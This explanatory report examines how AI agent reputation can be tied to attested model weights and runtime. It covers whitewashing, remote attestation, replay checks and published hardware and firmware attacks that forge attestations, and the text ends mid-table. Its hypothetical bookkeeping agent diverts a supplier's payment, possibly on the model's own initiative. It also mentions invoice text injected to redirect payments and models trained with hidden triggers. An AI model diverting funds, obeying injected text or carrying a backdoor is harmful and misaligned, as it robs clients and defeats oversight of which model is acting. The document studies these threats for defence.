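# Tying an AI agent's reputation to its attested model and runtime

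## Why an AI agent can escape its record by changing its name

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step towards a goal, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and some agents now handle money. For example, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases since January 2026, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). People need some way to judge a stranger's agent before they deal with it. They usually consult its reputation record, which is the stored history of its past conduct.

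Suppose a small firm hires a bookkeeping agent that has forty good reviews on an online marketplace. For three months the agent matches invoices to payments without a mistake, and then it sends a supplier's money to an account the supplier has never heard of. The firm complains, and the marketplace adds the complaint to the agent's record. The operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change or restart it) shuts the agent down and starts the same program under a new name the next morning. To the next client, it looks like a new agent with no history. Whether the operator planned the theft or the model arrived at it unprompted, the same program is working again, and the complaint is recorded only under its old name.

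### What the record was supposed to do

A record helps a client predict how an agent will behave. It also deters misconduct, because somebody loses future business when a complaint is posted. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) makes the same distinction between reputations that signal underlying skill and reputations that motivate good performance. A record can serve one purpose without the other, because prediction only requires the future agent to resemble the past one, while deterrence requires someone who minds the loss. In the bookkeeping case, that is most plausibly the operator.

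*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should delegate tasks to one another, would use a record for both purposes. Clients would filter candidates by reputation, cap the transactions of low-trust agents and supervise them closely, and leave well-reputed agents mostly alone. A damaged reputation would then reduce an agent's later earnings. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a form of capital with two dimensions, the quality of the ratings and the amount of evidence behind them. An agent with forty good reviews gets more work than one with two. Clients also entrust more to it, so a thief could steal more.

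Abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing, and it defeats both purposes of reputation. The next client has no history from which to predict the agent's behavior, and the operator loses only the good reviews, which matter only as much as the time it takes to earn new ones.

A Sybil attack is a different trick with the same raw material. Here one party poses as many to gain influence or fabricate ratings. If the forty good reviews had come from forty accounts that the operator also controlled, that would have been a Sybil attack. A whitewasher uses names one after another to lose a bad history; a Sybil attacker uses them side by side to manufacture a good one. (Ratings are cheap to fabricate as well: on ERC-8004, a registry standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, submitting one costs a median of about five cents, according to *AgentValve*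 (2026).)

### Why newcomers pay for free names

The obvious response to whitewashing is to distrust anyone without a history. Friedman and Resnick worked out how much harm this does and whether a more sophisticated rule could avoid it.

In their model, players from a large population are paired at random each period to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of new ones arrives, so a player stays for 1/α periods on average. Players can look up the full history of any name but can't see who is behind it.

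When names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except those who broke the rule in the previous period. The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2, and take a new name so that others cooperate with it again in the next period, as the bookkeeping agent does.

In theory, agents could deter cheating even when they can change their names, by agreeing that everybody will cheat forever once anybody has cheated. Even a single theft would then be ruinous for the thief. But one malicious agent or one accidental mistake would end cooperation permanently, and in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

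The arrangement that does survive is one that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they have a history of their own. A newcomer who pays dues loses 1 where cooperation would have brought 1, and the veteran gets 2, so between them they end up with 1 instead of 2. The rate has to be just high enough that cheating and coming back as a newcomer gains nothing. In a large population with rare mistakes it works out at

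1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

of the meetings between a newcomer and a veteran. If players stay for ten periods on average, that is about 58% of them. The average payoff per period falls from 1 to

1 − α / (2 − α)

which for the same players is about 0.95. Over a whole stay each player is down by roughly half a point.

The loss grows from 5% as turnover rises, and is 14% when players stay four periods on average. A market where operators launch agents for a few jobs and then retire them would be towards the high-turnover end.

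The stronger result is that no other equilibrium does significantly better. Veterans must do enough better than newcomers, on average, that nobody gains by cheating and re-entering. Dues create that gap in the least wasteful way, by moving value from newcomers to veterans. So even a smarter marketplace could not drop the distrust of newcomers. Honest newcomers bear the dues because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. In practice, dues can mean that an eBay seller ships at once to an established buyer but waits for a newcomer's cheque to clear. When two people trade cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation has to post their card first.

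An entry fee would make the dues explicit and, if the players shared the proceeds, need not waste anything. But because people differ in wealth, a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would shut out poor honest players. Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one certified name per social arena, using a cryptographic technique called blind signatures so that it never learns which name went to whom. People stay anonymous but cannot start afresh, and players treat anyone without a certified name as a suspect. In the model, this restores full cooperation except for mistakes, but it requires an intermediary who can tell whether two requests come from the same person.

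### Why somebody has to vouch for names

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the paper that gave the attack its name, showed that participants in a large open network practically cannot replace the intermediary by checking one another.

A computer on such a network can observe only identities, meaning names that persist from one message to the next. To check how many separate entities are behind them without a trusted agency, it can either test the identities itself or rely on those it has already accepted to vouch for others.

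Testing means setting a task that one entity could not do alone, such as solving many puzzles at once or storing a great deal of data. An attacker with fifty times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as fifty participants. If the tests do not all happen at the same time, the attacker can pass as any number of participants by passing one test, freeing the machine and taking the next test under another name.

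Letting accepted names vouch for new ones makes the problem worse. Suppose a name is accepted once ten accepted names vouch for it. An attacker who gets ten false names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with minimal resources can get a hundred names accepted if a thousand honest participants run their checks at different times, because it can present a different name to each group of ten, and each group will vouch for the name it checked.

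To stop all this, every participant would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test every name simultaneously, and the system would have to require more vouchers than it has faulty participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at scale, and a market of agents seems unlikely to come closer to meeting them when some operators rent data-centre hardware and others run a laptop. A better formula for calculating reputation from ratings helps only up to a point. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation formula, roughly one that treats all names alike, can be immune to Sybil attacks, although some asymmetric ones can.

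Whitewashing is easier to prevent in closed networks. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026), a design for servers that store data near mobile users, blocks it by making every server authenticate before joining. This requires someone to run the authentication, and Douceur warned that such authorities are easy to overlook. One of his examples was a platform that tied machines to cryptographic keys embedded in their hardware. It might well thwart Sybil attacks, but it relied on the company behind the keys to do so. Any scheme that identifies agents by their hardware also relies on such a company.

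### What is different about agents

Older work on pseudonyms was about people. Someone who changes names online is still the same person, and in many markets something other than the name identifies them. Gatta and colleagues list verified payment instruments, business credentials, contracts and identity checks, any of which can link a seller's past misconduct to their next account. An agent in an open market may have none of these. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but that agents people host themselves have no comparable issuer.

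Copying an agent costs almost nothing, and the copy needs no training. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, observes that one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. An operator who wanted a hundred human bookkeepers would have to find and train a hundred people, but the hundredth copy of an agent can immediately reconcile invoices as well as the original. An operator who replaces an agent to escape a bad record therefore loses only its reviews, and can have the replacement running before the complaint appears.

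An operator can also keep an agent's name and change the model behind it. The bookkeeping agent's operator might earn forty good reviews with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap or tampered one. The reviews would stay on the agent's record but describe a model it no longer uses. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists such model swapping among the threats that an agent identity system must address. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that classical reputation algorithms such as EigenTrust assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address replaced code. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for agents, describes a hypothetical agent that over time receives updated weights, a modified system prompt and new conversational context. Even if everyone involved acts in good faith, it is unclear whether that agent's old reviews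 still apply.

Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives some idea of how easily agents can get new names. On 31 January, the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), the database held login tokens for 1.5 million registered agents and a table of about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Reid and colleagues cite these totals as evidence of identity fabrication. The site did not limit how fast a script could register new agents or check that an "agent" was an AI.

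The source supports the numbers, but a large part of the total may be one man's demonstration. Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, as Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* (2026) reported. Many names were also idle. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which collected two months of posts and comments, found about 175,000 distinct agents. Dividing all registrations by all owners probably also overstates how many agents a typical owner has, because an agent can register before any human claims it. By 1 October the site showed 2.92 million registered agents, of which only 214,000, or 7.3%, had a verified link to a human, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026).

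Even a count of owners only counts accounts. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 owner accounts on X and found that 31% had no followers, which may mean that people created them just to own agents. Of 22,020 early agents, 31% belonged to batches that shared a base name, the largest with 167 variations on "coalition_node". These figures don't measure whitewashing directly, but they show a market of sorts in which one could infer almost nothing about the number of parties from the number of names.

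### Filing the record under the agent itself

The remedy described in the following sections needs three technologies. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly build another file that gives the same one. A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can forge it without the secret key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it.

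The proposal is to file an agent's record under the software and data it runs on instead of the name its operator gives it. The operator runs the agent in a TEE, which takes hashes, called measurements, of the software and data it loads. The hardware signs a statement of the measurements that a distant party can check, which is called remote attestation. The marketplace or the client acts as verifier. It compares the statement with the values it expects and combines the measurements into a single hash, the agent digest, under which it files reviews and complaints. If the operator relaunches the bookkeeping agent unchanged under a new name, the digest stays the same and the complaint remains on its record. If the operator swaps the model, the digest changes and the forty good reviews no longer apply. If the operator alters the model slightly to get a digest with no complaints, fingerprinting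 is supposed to recognise the model anyway from telltale patterns in its weights or answers.

Part of this is already familiar from security engineering. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a client use remote attestation to confirm that the correct, unmodified agent code is running before handing over sensitive data. Attaching a history to the attested code goes a step further, and it forces a choice about what exactly the history belongs to. In the bookkeeping case there are four candidates:

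- **The weights**, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. A complaint filed here reaches every other business that runs the same model, however honestly.
- **The configuration**, meaning everything around the weights that shapes the agent's behaviour: system prompt, tools, sampling settings, memory and surrounding code. This describes the bookkeeper much more closely, but the operator can edit it in seconds.
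- **The running copy**, one deployment with its own configuration and history. It is the thing that actually moved the money, and it ceased to exist when the operator shut it down.
- **The operator**, who persists through every relaunch and has the most to lose, but whom a measurement of software does not identify.

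## How remote attestation shows which weights and software are running

A marketplace that files complaints under an agent's weights or configuration has to know what they are, but it sees only the agent's messages. The operator of the bookkeeping agent can claim to run any model with any prompt. Remote attestation gives the marketplace evidence of which weights and software are running, so it doesn't have to rely on the operator's claim.

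The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has a common vocabulary for remote attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the machine that produces evidence about itself the attester. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result, which the relying party uses to decide whether to deal with the attester. In the bookkeeping case, the operator's server is the attester and the client is the relying party. The client or the marketplace can leave the verifier's work to a specialist service.

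The verifier relies on two other parties. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly. A reference value provider publishes the expected hashes of approved software. If either is wrong or dishonest, the verifier can accept a machine it should reject, even if it performs every check correctly.

### From power-on to a running agent

Cloud servers run many virtual machines under a hypervisor, a program that divides the hardware among them. Normally, whoever controls the hypervisor can read and change the memory of every virtual machine. A confidential virtual machine is a trusted execution environment (TEE) large enough to hold a whole operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

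The company Tinfoil (2026) serves AI models from such machines. When one of them starts, the processor hashes the firmware (the first code to run), the operating system's kernel, and the kernel command line, a short string of start-up settings. According to Tinfoil's documentation, that string contains the hash of a configuration file, and the boot code checks the file on disk against that hash. The machine waits until after this check to open the volumes that hold the weights and start the program that runs the model.

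The order matters because each layer has to measure the next one before starting it. If a kernel supplied its own hash, a tampered kernel could supply the hash of a clean one. Birkholz and colleagues add that no layer may be able to alter what the layer below recorded about it. Hardware can enforce this with registers that software can extend but not overwrite. When a component loads, the register changes to

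new value = hash(old value ‖ hash of the component)

where ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. A malicious program that loads last can push the register on to some further value, but it cannot find an input that brings back the value of a clean machine.

Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it. Douceur pointed out this dependence in hardware-based identities, and none of the steps below removes it.

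### Checking weights that load after the measurement

The processor takes its launch measurement before the machine reads the weights from disk, so an attestation based on that measurement alone would be the same whether the server then loaded the bookkeeper's usual model or a tampered copy. Tinfoil's tool Modelwrap addresses this by including in the launch measurement both the expected hash of the weights and the code that will check the weights against it.

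Modelwrap cuts the weight files into blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each block. It packs these hashes into new blocks of 128, hashes those, and repeats until one 32-byte hash, the root, is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and changing any bit of the weights changes its root. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, but the tree above them is only four levels high, so the machine can check any block against the root with five hashes.

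Whenever the program that runs the model reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block, follows the tree up to the root and compares the result with the root hash in the kernel command line. If the two differ, the read fails. Because the processor has already measured the kernel and its command line, the attestation covers the weights before the machine has read any of them. Android phones have used dm-verity to protect their system files since 2013.

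Checking every disk read prevents a malicious hypervisor from altering the weights unnoticed before the machine loads them. Checking a signature on the files once, after downloading them, would be simpler but would miss any changes made after that check.

The hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files. Tinfoil took a little over 13 minutes to build it for Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, and it only has to be built once. Loading weights from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks on. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, and their integrity depends on the isolation of the TEE.

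Anyone can download a public model, build the hash tree from its weights and confirm the root. With private weights, outsiders can confirm only that the root is the same as last time. This is still useful for reputation, because a marketplace could keep a history for a model it has never seen.

### The GPU's own attestation

Large models run on GPUs, which the processor's measurements do not cover. Recent NVIDIA GPUs therefore have a confidential mode and a separate attestation. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) describe both in *ENCLAVEX*, a design for running AI on untrusted clouds.

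Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once. The GPU puts the nonce and its own measurements in a report, signs the report with an attestation key it derived while booting, and returns it. A second key, embedded in the device, signs the attestation key, and a series of certificates connects the second key to NVIDIA. The verifier checks all the signatures and certificates, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then fetches NVIDIA's list of correct measurements for the driver and firmware in use, and compares them with those in the report.

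This report covers the GPU's firmware, driver and security settings, but not the bookkeeper's model. The measured software on the processor's side connects the weights to the GPU. It read them under dm-verity's checks and sent them to the GPU across an encrypted link.

### The challenge and the verdict

The processor's measurements also go into a signed statement. On Intel hardware, the virtual machine gets a report of its measurements from the TDX module and passes it to a separate enclave on the same host. The enclave signs the report, and Intel calls the signed report a quote. The signing key has a certificate that chains back to Intel.

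The quote also has to contain a fresh nonce from the verifier. Otherwise the operator could save a quote from when the server ran the honest bookkeeper and present it while running something else. But the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine's state can change immediately after signing, and that the signed values may be much older than the signature. For example, a server that booted in March can sign its March measurements months later.

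Someone may be able to change the machine after it has been measured. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, software that manages many cloud deployments. Its administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and inspect it as a privileged user. Their design therefore adds a kernel module that hashes the application itself. A separate service releases the keys the application needs to decrypt its data only after checking that hash.

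For a machine with both kinds of chip, Intel describes two independent verifiers, its own Trust Authority for the processor and an NVIDIA service for the GPU. The results can reach the client in two ways, and Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the AI company uses both for its encrypted model hosting. On Intel machines, the server gets a signed token from Intel, valid for a few minutes, and shows it to clients. On AMD machines, the client's own software sends the nonce, receives the raw evidence and judges it, relying on an outside verifier only for the GPU. An agent that deals with many strangers would probably find the signed token more convenient, since it can show the same one to all of them.

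Someone has to know what the hashes should be, and a hash is meaningless to a client who can't connect it to any software. Cohere publishes its source code and builds it reproducibly, so an outsider can compile it and get the same hashes. It also publishes the approved hashes as signed releases, with entries in a public log.

A marketplace that only wanted to keep records could check that today's software is the same as yesterday's without knowing what that software does. This is risky because a program that nobody has inspected might fetch its real instructions over the network after launch, so its behavior could change while its measurements stayed the same.

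### Tying later messages to the measured machine

At this point the client knows that some machine with the right measurements answered a challenge, but not yet that the same machine is handling its invoices. The operator might forward the challenge to a server with those measurements and process the invoices on a different one.

To ensure that a client is communicating with the attested machine, the TEE usually generates its own key. In Cohere's system, the confidential virtual machine creates a key pair at startup and keeps the private key in protected memory. It puts the public key in a data field of the attestation report, and the hardware signs this field together with the measurements. The client encrypts its requests with that public key, so only the attested machine can read them.

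An agent could use a signing key in the same way. When the bookkeeper signed a payment instruction, the client could trace the signature to the key, the key to the measurements, and the measurements to the chip's manufacturer. After a restart, the machine would generate a new key because the old one was lost with the memory that held it. An operator can also discard a key as easily as a name, so the agent's record has to attach to the measurements.

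Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried to tie a single recorded outcome to the state of the platform that produced it. Many agents already keep signed logs of their actions, but the software under suspicion writes the log. The signature shows which key signed an entry, but not what software was using the key.

The experiment ran on a workstation with an emulated Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. A simulated boot filled four of the TPM's registers, one of them with a digest that stood for the model. Sokolov then made up a record of an agent's action and hashed its outcome with a fresh nonce. The TPM signed this hash and the register values, and a small program acted as the verifier.

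In the first of four test cases, the quote had the expected register values and a fresh nonce, and the verifier accepted it. In the second, Sokolov put a different digest in the model's register. The signature was still valid, but the values no longer matched, so the verifier marked the quote "contested". In the third, an old quote was replayed against a new nonce, and the verifier marked it "expired". In the fourth, the verifier rejected a forged outcome accompanying a valid quote, so the bookkeeper's operator could not rewrite the log entry for the stolen payment and keep the original quote as proof.

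These results follow from how hashes and signatures work, so the experiment mainly shows that the parts fit together. Sokolov states that an emulated chip cannot support any claim about hardware security, and the experiment did not run a model. The binding shows only that an outcome and a platform state belong together. Some program on the platform requested a signature on that hash, and whether the model wrote the outcome depends on which other programs could have requested it.

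Random sampling further limits the evidence. A language model usually picks each token (a word or a fragment of one) at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same input can give different answers. The binding between the model and the answer still holds, but nobody can re-run the input later to confirm that the model gives that answer unless the machine also measures the sampling settings and the random number generator's starting state. Even then, the re-run needs an identical numerical set-up, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then changes the result.

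### The price in speed

Attestation is quick. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs on a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H200 GPU. Their verifier ran on the same machine with Intel's certificates already stored, and it skipped some checks because the processor was a pre-production model. A check across a network would take somewhat longer, but the delay would hardly matter for a bookkeeping agent that attests once per session.

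Running the model inside the TEE can add much more overhead. The table compares the H200 results with measurements on the newer B200, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid (2026) of the company Confidential.ai, reports the B200 measurements, which compare runs on one server with confidential computing on and off. SGLang is an open-source program for serving models.

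| Hardware | Model | Workload | Throughput cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 128 tokens in, 128 out, batches of 1 to 64 | 35.0 to 62.8% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3 8B | Standard SGLang, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34 to 39% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5 72B | Patched SGLang, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | under 1% |
| 4 B200s | MiniMax M2.7 (229B) | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | about 1.5% |
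| 8 B200s | MiniMax M2.7 (229B) | The same | about 3.6% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax M2.7 (229B) | The same, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% |
| 8 B200s | In-house models of 41B and 43B | Training | 10 to 13% |

The GPU calculates about as fast as before, and the delay comes from the encrypted traffic around it. Asad and Grunseid found that every job the processor submits to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. When a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model generated text on vLLM, another serving program, each step involved about 185 submissions, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds.

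Most of this slowdown is avoidable. Software can record a sequence of jobs and submit it as one, which in a synthetic test cut the time per step from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times. Standard SGLang also loses time because confidential mode makes it wait for each token to travel back to the processor, but a patch fixes that. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. It slows reading the prompt the most, so a long answer spreads the added time over more tokens. An agent that mostly writes short tool calls may therefore be closer to the 14% in the table than to the 1.5%.

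On standard software, a small model lost over a third of its throughput on the B200 as well, so the table is not evidence that Blackwell solved a problem that the H200 had. The H200 test also used a small model, and its overhead tended to fall as batches grew, as one would expect if fixed delays caused it.

### Re-running the model instead

Many operators have no access to such hardware. An agent's developer often rents the model through a provider's interface, and Zhou (2026) notes in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that most of these services do not offer attestation. One substitute is replay, in which whoever sends the agent a task signs the input. The verifier later runs the declared model on the same input and compares the result with the agent's original output.

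Zhou tested how well this identifies a model, using nine models from seven providers with random sampling turned off. The main measure was the share of positions at which two texts have the same character. On average, two runs of the same model matched at 54% of positions, and runs of different models at 11%. The same-model figure was 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. One extra word near the beginning can lower the score sharply because it shifts everything after it. The cut-off that best separated same-model from different-model pairs was 14.6%, and Kimi K2.5's average is so close to it that many genuine runs must fail.

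Replay worked better against deliberate tampering. Zhou trained hidden triggers into three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and ten test prompts were enough to detect the altered version about 99% of the time. The tampering was detectable because the training had also changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts.

A clean series of checks also puts a limit on how often the agent can be deviating. If n randomly chosen interactions all pass, then with confidence 1 − α the share that would fail is at most

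1 − α^(1/n)

At 99% confidence, 50 checks bring this down to about 9% and 500 checks to about 0.9%. An operator who switched to a different model for one payment in a thousand could still pass all 500. The formula also assumes that the operator cannot tell which interactions the verifier will pick, so the verifier should choose them after they have taken place.

Replay shows that the outputs are consistent with the declared model on the sampled inputs. The client does not have to trust a chip manufacturer, but it does have to trust the sender's record of the input and whoever reruns the model. If the weights are private, that may be the same provider whose honesty is in question. Somebody also has to keep the inputs and show them to the verifier, which a firm may not want to do with its suppliers' invoices.

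### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof would in principle avoid both the special hardware and the disclosure of the weights. It convinces others that a particular program produced a particular output from data the prover has committed to, without revealing the data. For a language model, it could show that weights with a given hash produced a given answer. The client would have to trust only the cryptography and the software that implements it.

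The obstacle is how long the proof takes to produce. Zhou gives a figure of about 120 seconds per interaction for a model with 7 billion parameters and cites *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system called BAID, but that paper does not support the figure. On an Apple M1 laptop chip, BAID took 15 seconds to prove that the right person was operating the agent, 31 seconds to prove that the agent's configuration matched the registered one, and about 40 seconds for each turn of conversation. None of these proofs covers the language model's own computation. The agent calls a model on a remote server, and the proof shows that the reply came from that server and that the agent's code processed it correctly. The client still has to trust the server's owner about which weights produced the reply. The 120 seconds is therefore a rough guess at the time a full proof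 would take, which neither Zhou nor Lin and colleagues measured.

Checking a proof is much faster than making one, and took between 14 and 93 milliseconds in the same tests. Zhang and colleagues, who build on BAID, suggest producing proofs in batches or only when there is a dispute. For the bookkeeper, waiting 40 seconds before a large payment might be acceptable anyway. Waiting for a dispute is less attractive, because by the time the client complains, the operator may have shut the agent down and have no reason to prove anything.

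Zhou also offers a much faster proof, which takes 174 milliseconds for a text of about a thousand characters. It proves only that an original output and its replay match closely enough, without the verifier having to read either. The verifier must still trust that whoever ran the replay used the declared model.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Birkholz and colleagues describe attestation as confirming that a system is in a good state, "for some value of 'good'". The reference values define what counts as good, and software can match them and still be unsafe. Cohere tells its customers that the attested code still has to be trustworthy, because it can read everything they send. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists dangers that confidential computing does not address, including a malicious system image from the model's provider, vulnerable code inside the protected machine, and physical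 attacks.

On the morning of the theft, the bookkeeper's server could have passed every check described above, with approved firmware and an approved kernel, weights that matched their root hash, a GPU in confidential mode, and a payment signed by a key from inside the TEE. The model may have misread an account number. An invoice may have contained hidden text telling it to pay someone else, which launch measurements would miss because they don't cover inputs received later. Or somebody may have trained the model to steal, in which case the hardware would still sign the hash of its weights.

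## How attestations can be forged or misdirected

Chip makers built confidential virtual machines for customers who rent servers from a cloud company and don't want to depend on the honesty of whoever controls its software. The threat model, meaning the attackers a design has to withstand, excludes someone who opens the server and attaches equipment to it. This may be tolerable for a bank on a large cloud, because the people who could open the server work in a guarded building for a company with a lot to lose. It is much less tolerable for a reputation record, because the operator whose conduct the record tracks may own the server, keep it in a spare room, and have the strongest motive of anyone to fake its attestation.

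*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, distinguishes three things that people often confuse: encrypted memory, proof of which software is running, and a statement of who has custody of the hardware. Chip makers supply only the first two. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, likewise point out that an attestation report certifies what a machine is running but not where the machine is. Blockchain networks faced this problem before agent markets did, because many of them admit any server that presents a valid attestation.

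### Attacks on the memory

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a physical attack using a device costing under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the equipment at about $170,000. The team built the device with second-hand parts. It sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The team used these patterns to recover the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestations, even though Intel's own checks rated the machine fully up to date. They could then sign a report with any measurements they liked, without running anything in a TEE.

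One of their targets was a language-model application built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in Intel TDX. The application passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation even though its workload was unprotected, because the team could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. With the processor's report forged, nothing tied the GPU to any particular model. The bookkeeping agent's operator could use the same trick to present the digest of a well-reviewed model while running another.

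*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that this attack does not expose AMD's attestation key, because AMD signs attestations in a separate security processor. But Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from software inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. An agent that signs its payment instructions keeps a key of this kind in protected memory. Anyone who steals it can sign instructions that a client will trace to a genuine, correctly measured machine.

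Intel told the team that a microcode update cannot repair the memory encryption in current processors. In a short notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no fix because the attack requires physical access. However, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD offers firmware updates as an extra layer of defence against another attack that needed physical access.

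In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues moved from listening to memory traffic to interfering with it (*DDRop*, 2026). Their board drops selected memory writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The memory encryption does not catch this because it cannot verify that data is current. The parts cost $159 when bought for ten boards, excluding labour and development. Someone has to visit the server once, for a few minutes, and the rest of the attack happens in software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier devices for this type of memory had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice, while DDRop runs at full speed.

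The most important result for reputation is that an attacker who owns a virtual machine on Intel TDX can forge its attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues started such a machine with software of their choice, then replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate machine. The processor signed the false measurement, even in TDX's stronger integrity mode. The effect on AMD's chips was more limited, and both companies placed the attack outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

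### Attacks that need only software

Three attacks on AMD processors show that forging an attestation doesn't always require physically tampering with the hardware, so a marketplace can't focus only on where servers are located.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, attacked AMD servers as they switched on their protections. During this step, a security processor fills in a table that records who may use each page of memory. The attack changed the server's start-up firmware so that some entries never reached the table, and the security processor did not detect this. The hypervisor could then read and alter a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. AMD's threat model already treated both the hypervisor and this firmware as untrusted, so the attack was in scope, and AMD fixed it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists updates released from November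 2025 on and the minimum versions a verifier should require.

The fix did not prevent other attacks on the same table. In November 2026 an ETH Zurich team published Mior, which corrupts the table through what the team says is a separate flaw. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own summary, calls the attack software-only, although it also needs a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which servers that run language models usually have. The team tested one chip of the newest generation and considers the previous two generations potentially affected.

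Others like Mior may follow. XCA describes the internal network of AMD's processors as a set of routing rules too complex to test exhaustively or verify formally.

The extraction of a root key from AMD's EPYC Milan processors goes deeper. Milan was the first generation to support SEV-SNP, and AMD had prepared for operators who might reinstall old, flawed firmware. The attestation key of each chip depends on the firmware version. The chip starts from a root secret and hashes it repeatedly, so that for version v of a firmware component, numbered from 0 to 255, the result is

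seed(v) = H^(255 − v)(root secret)

where H^n means applying the hash n times. Newer firmware stops after fewer hashes. Old firmware can hash its own seed further to get the seeds of still older versions, but it can't reverse a hash to get a newer one, so it cannot pass for an updated system.

The arrangement depends on nobody learning the root secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained it using only software, starting from outdated firmware, and could then sign valid reports for any firmware version. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step a "legacy attack" that has been impossible on modern firmware since a 2021 update. The update helps customers only if the server's owner is honest, because a dishonest owner can reinstall the old firmware, extract the secret, and sign reports that claim the latest version. AMD told Shen and Qin that it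 saw no need to act on the second step because it depends on the first.

| Attack and date made public | What failed | Access needed | Equipment | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Memory traffic revealed Intel's attestation key | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Out of scope; no fix |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD's memory protections did not start properly | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | None | Updates from November 2025 |
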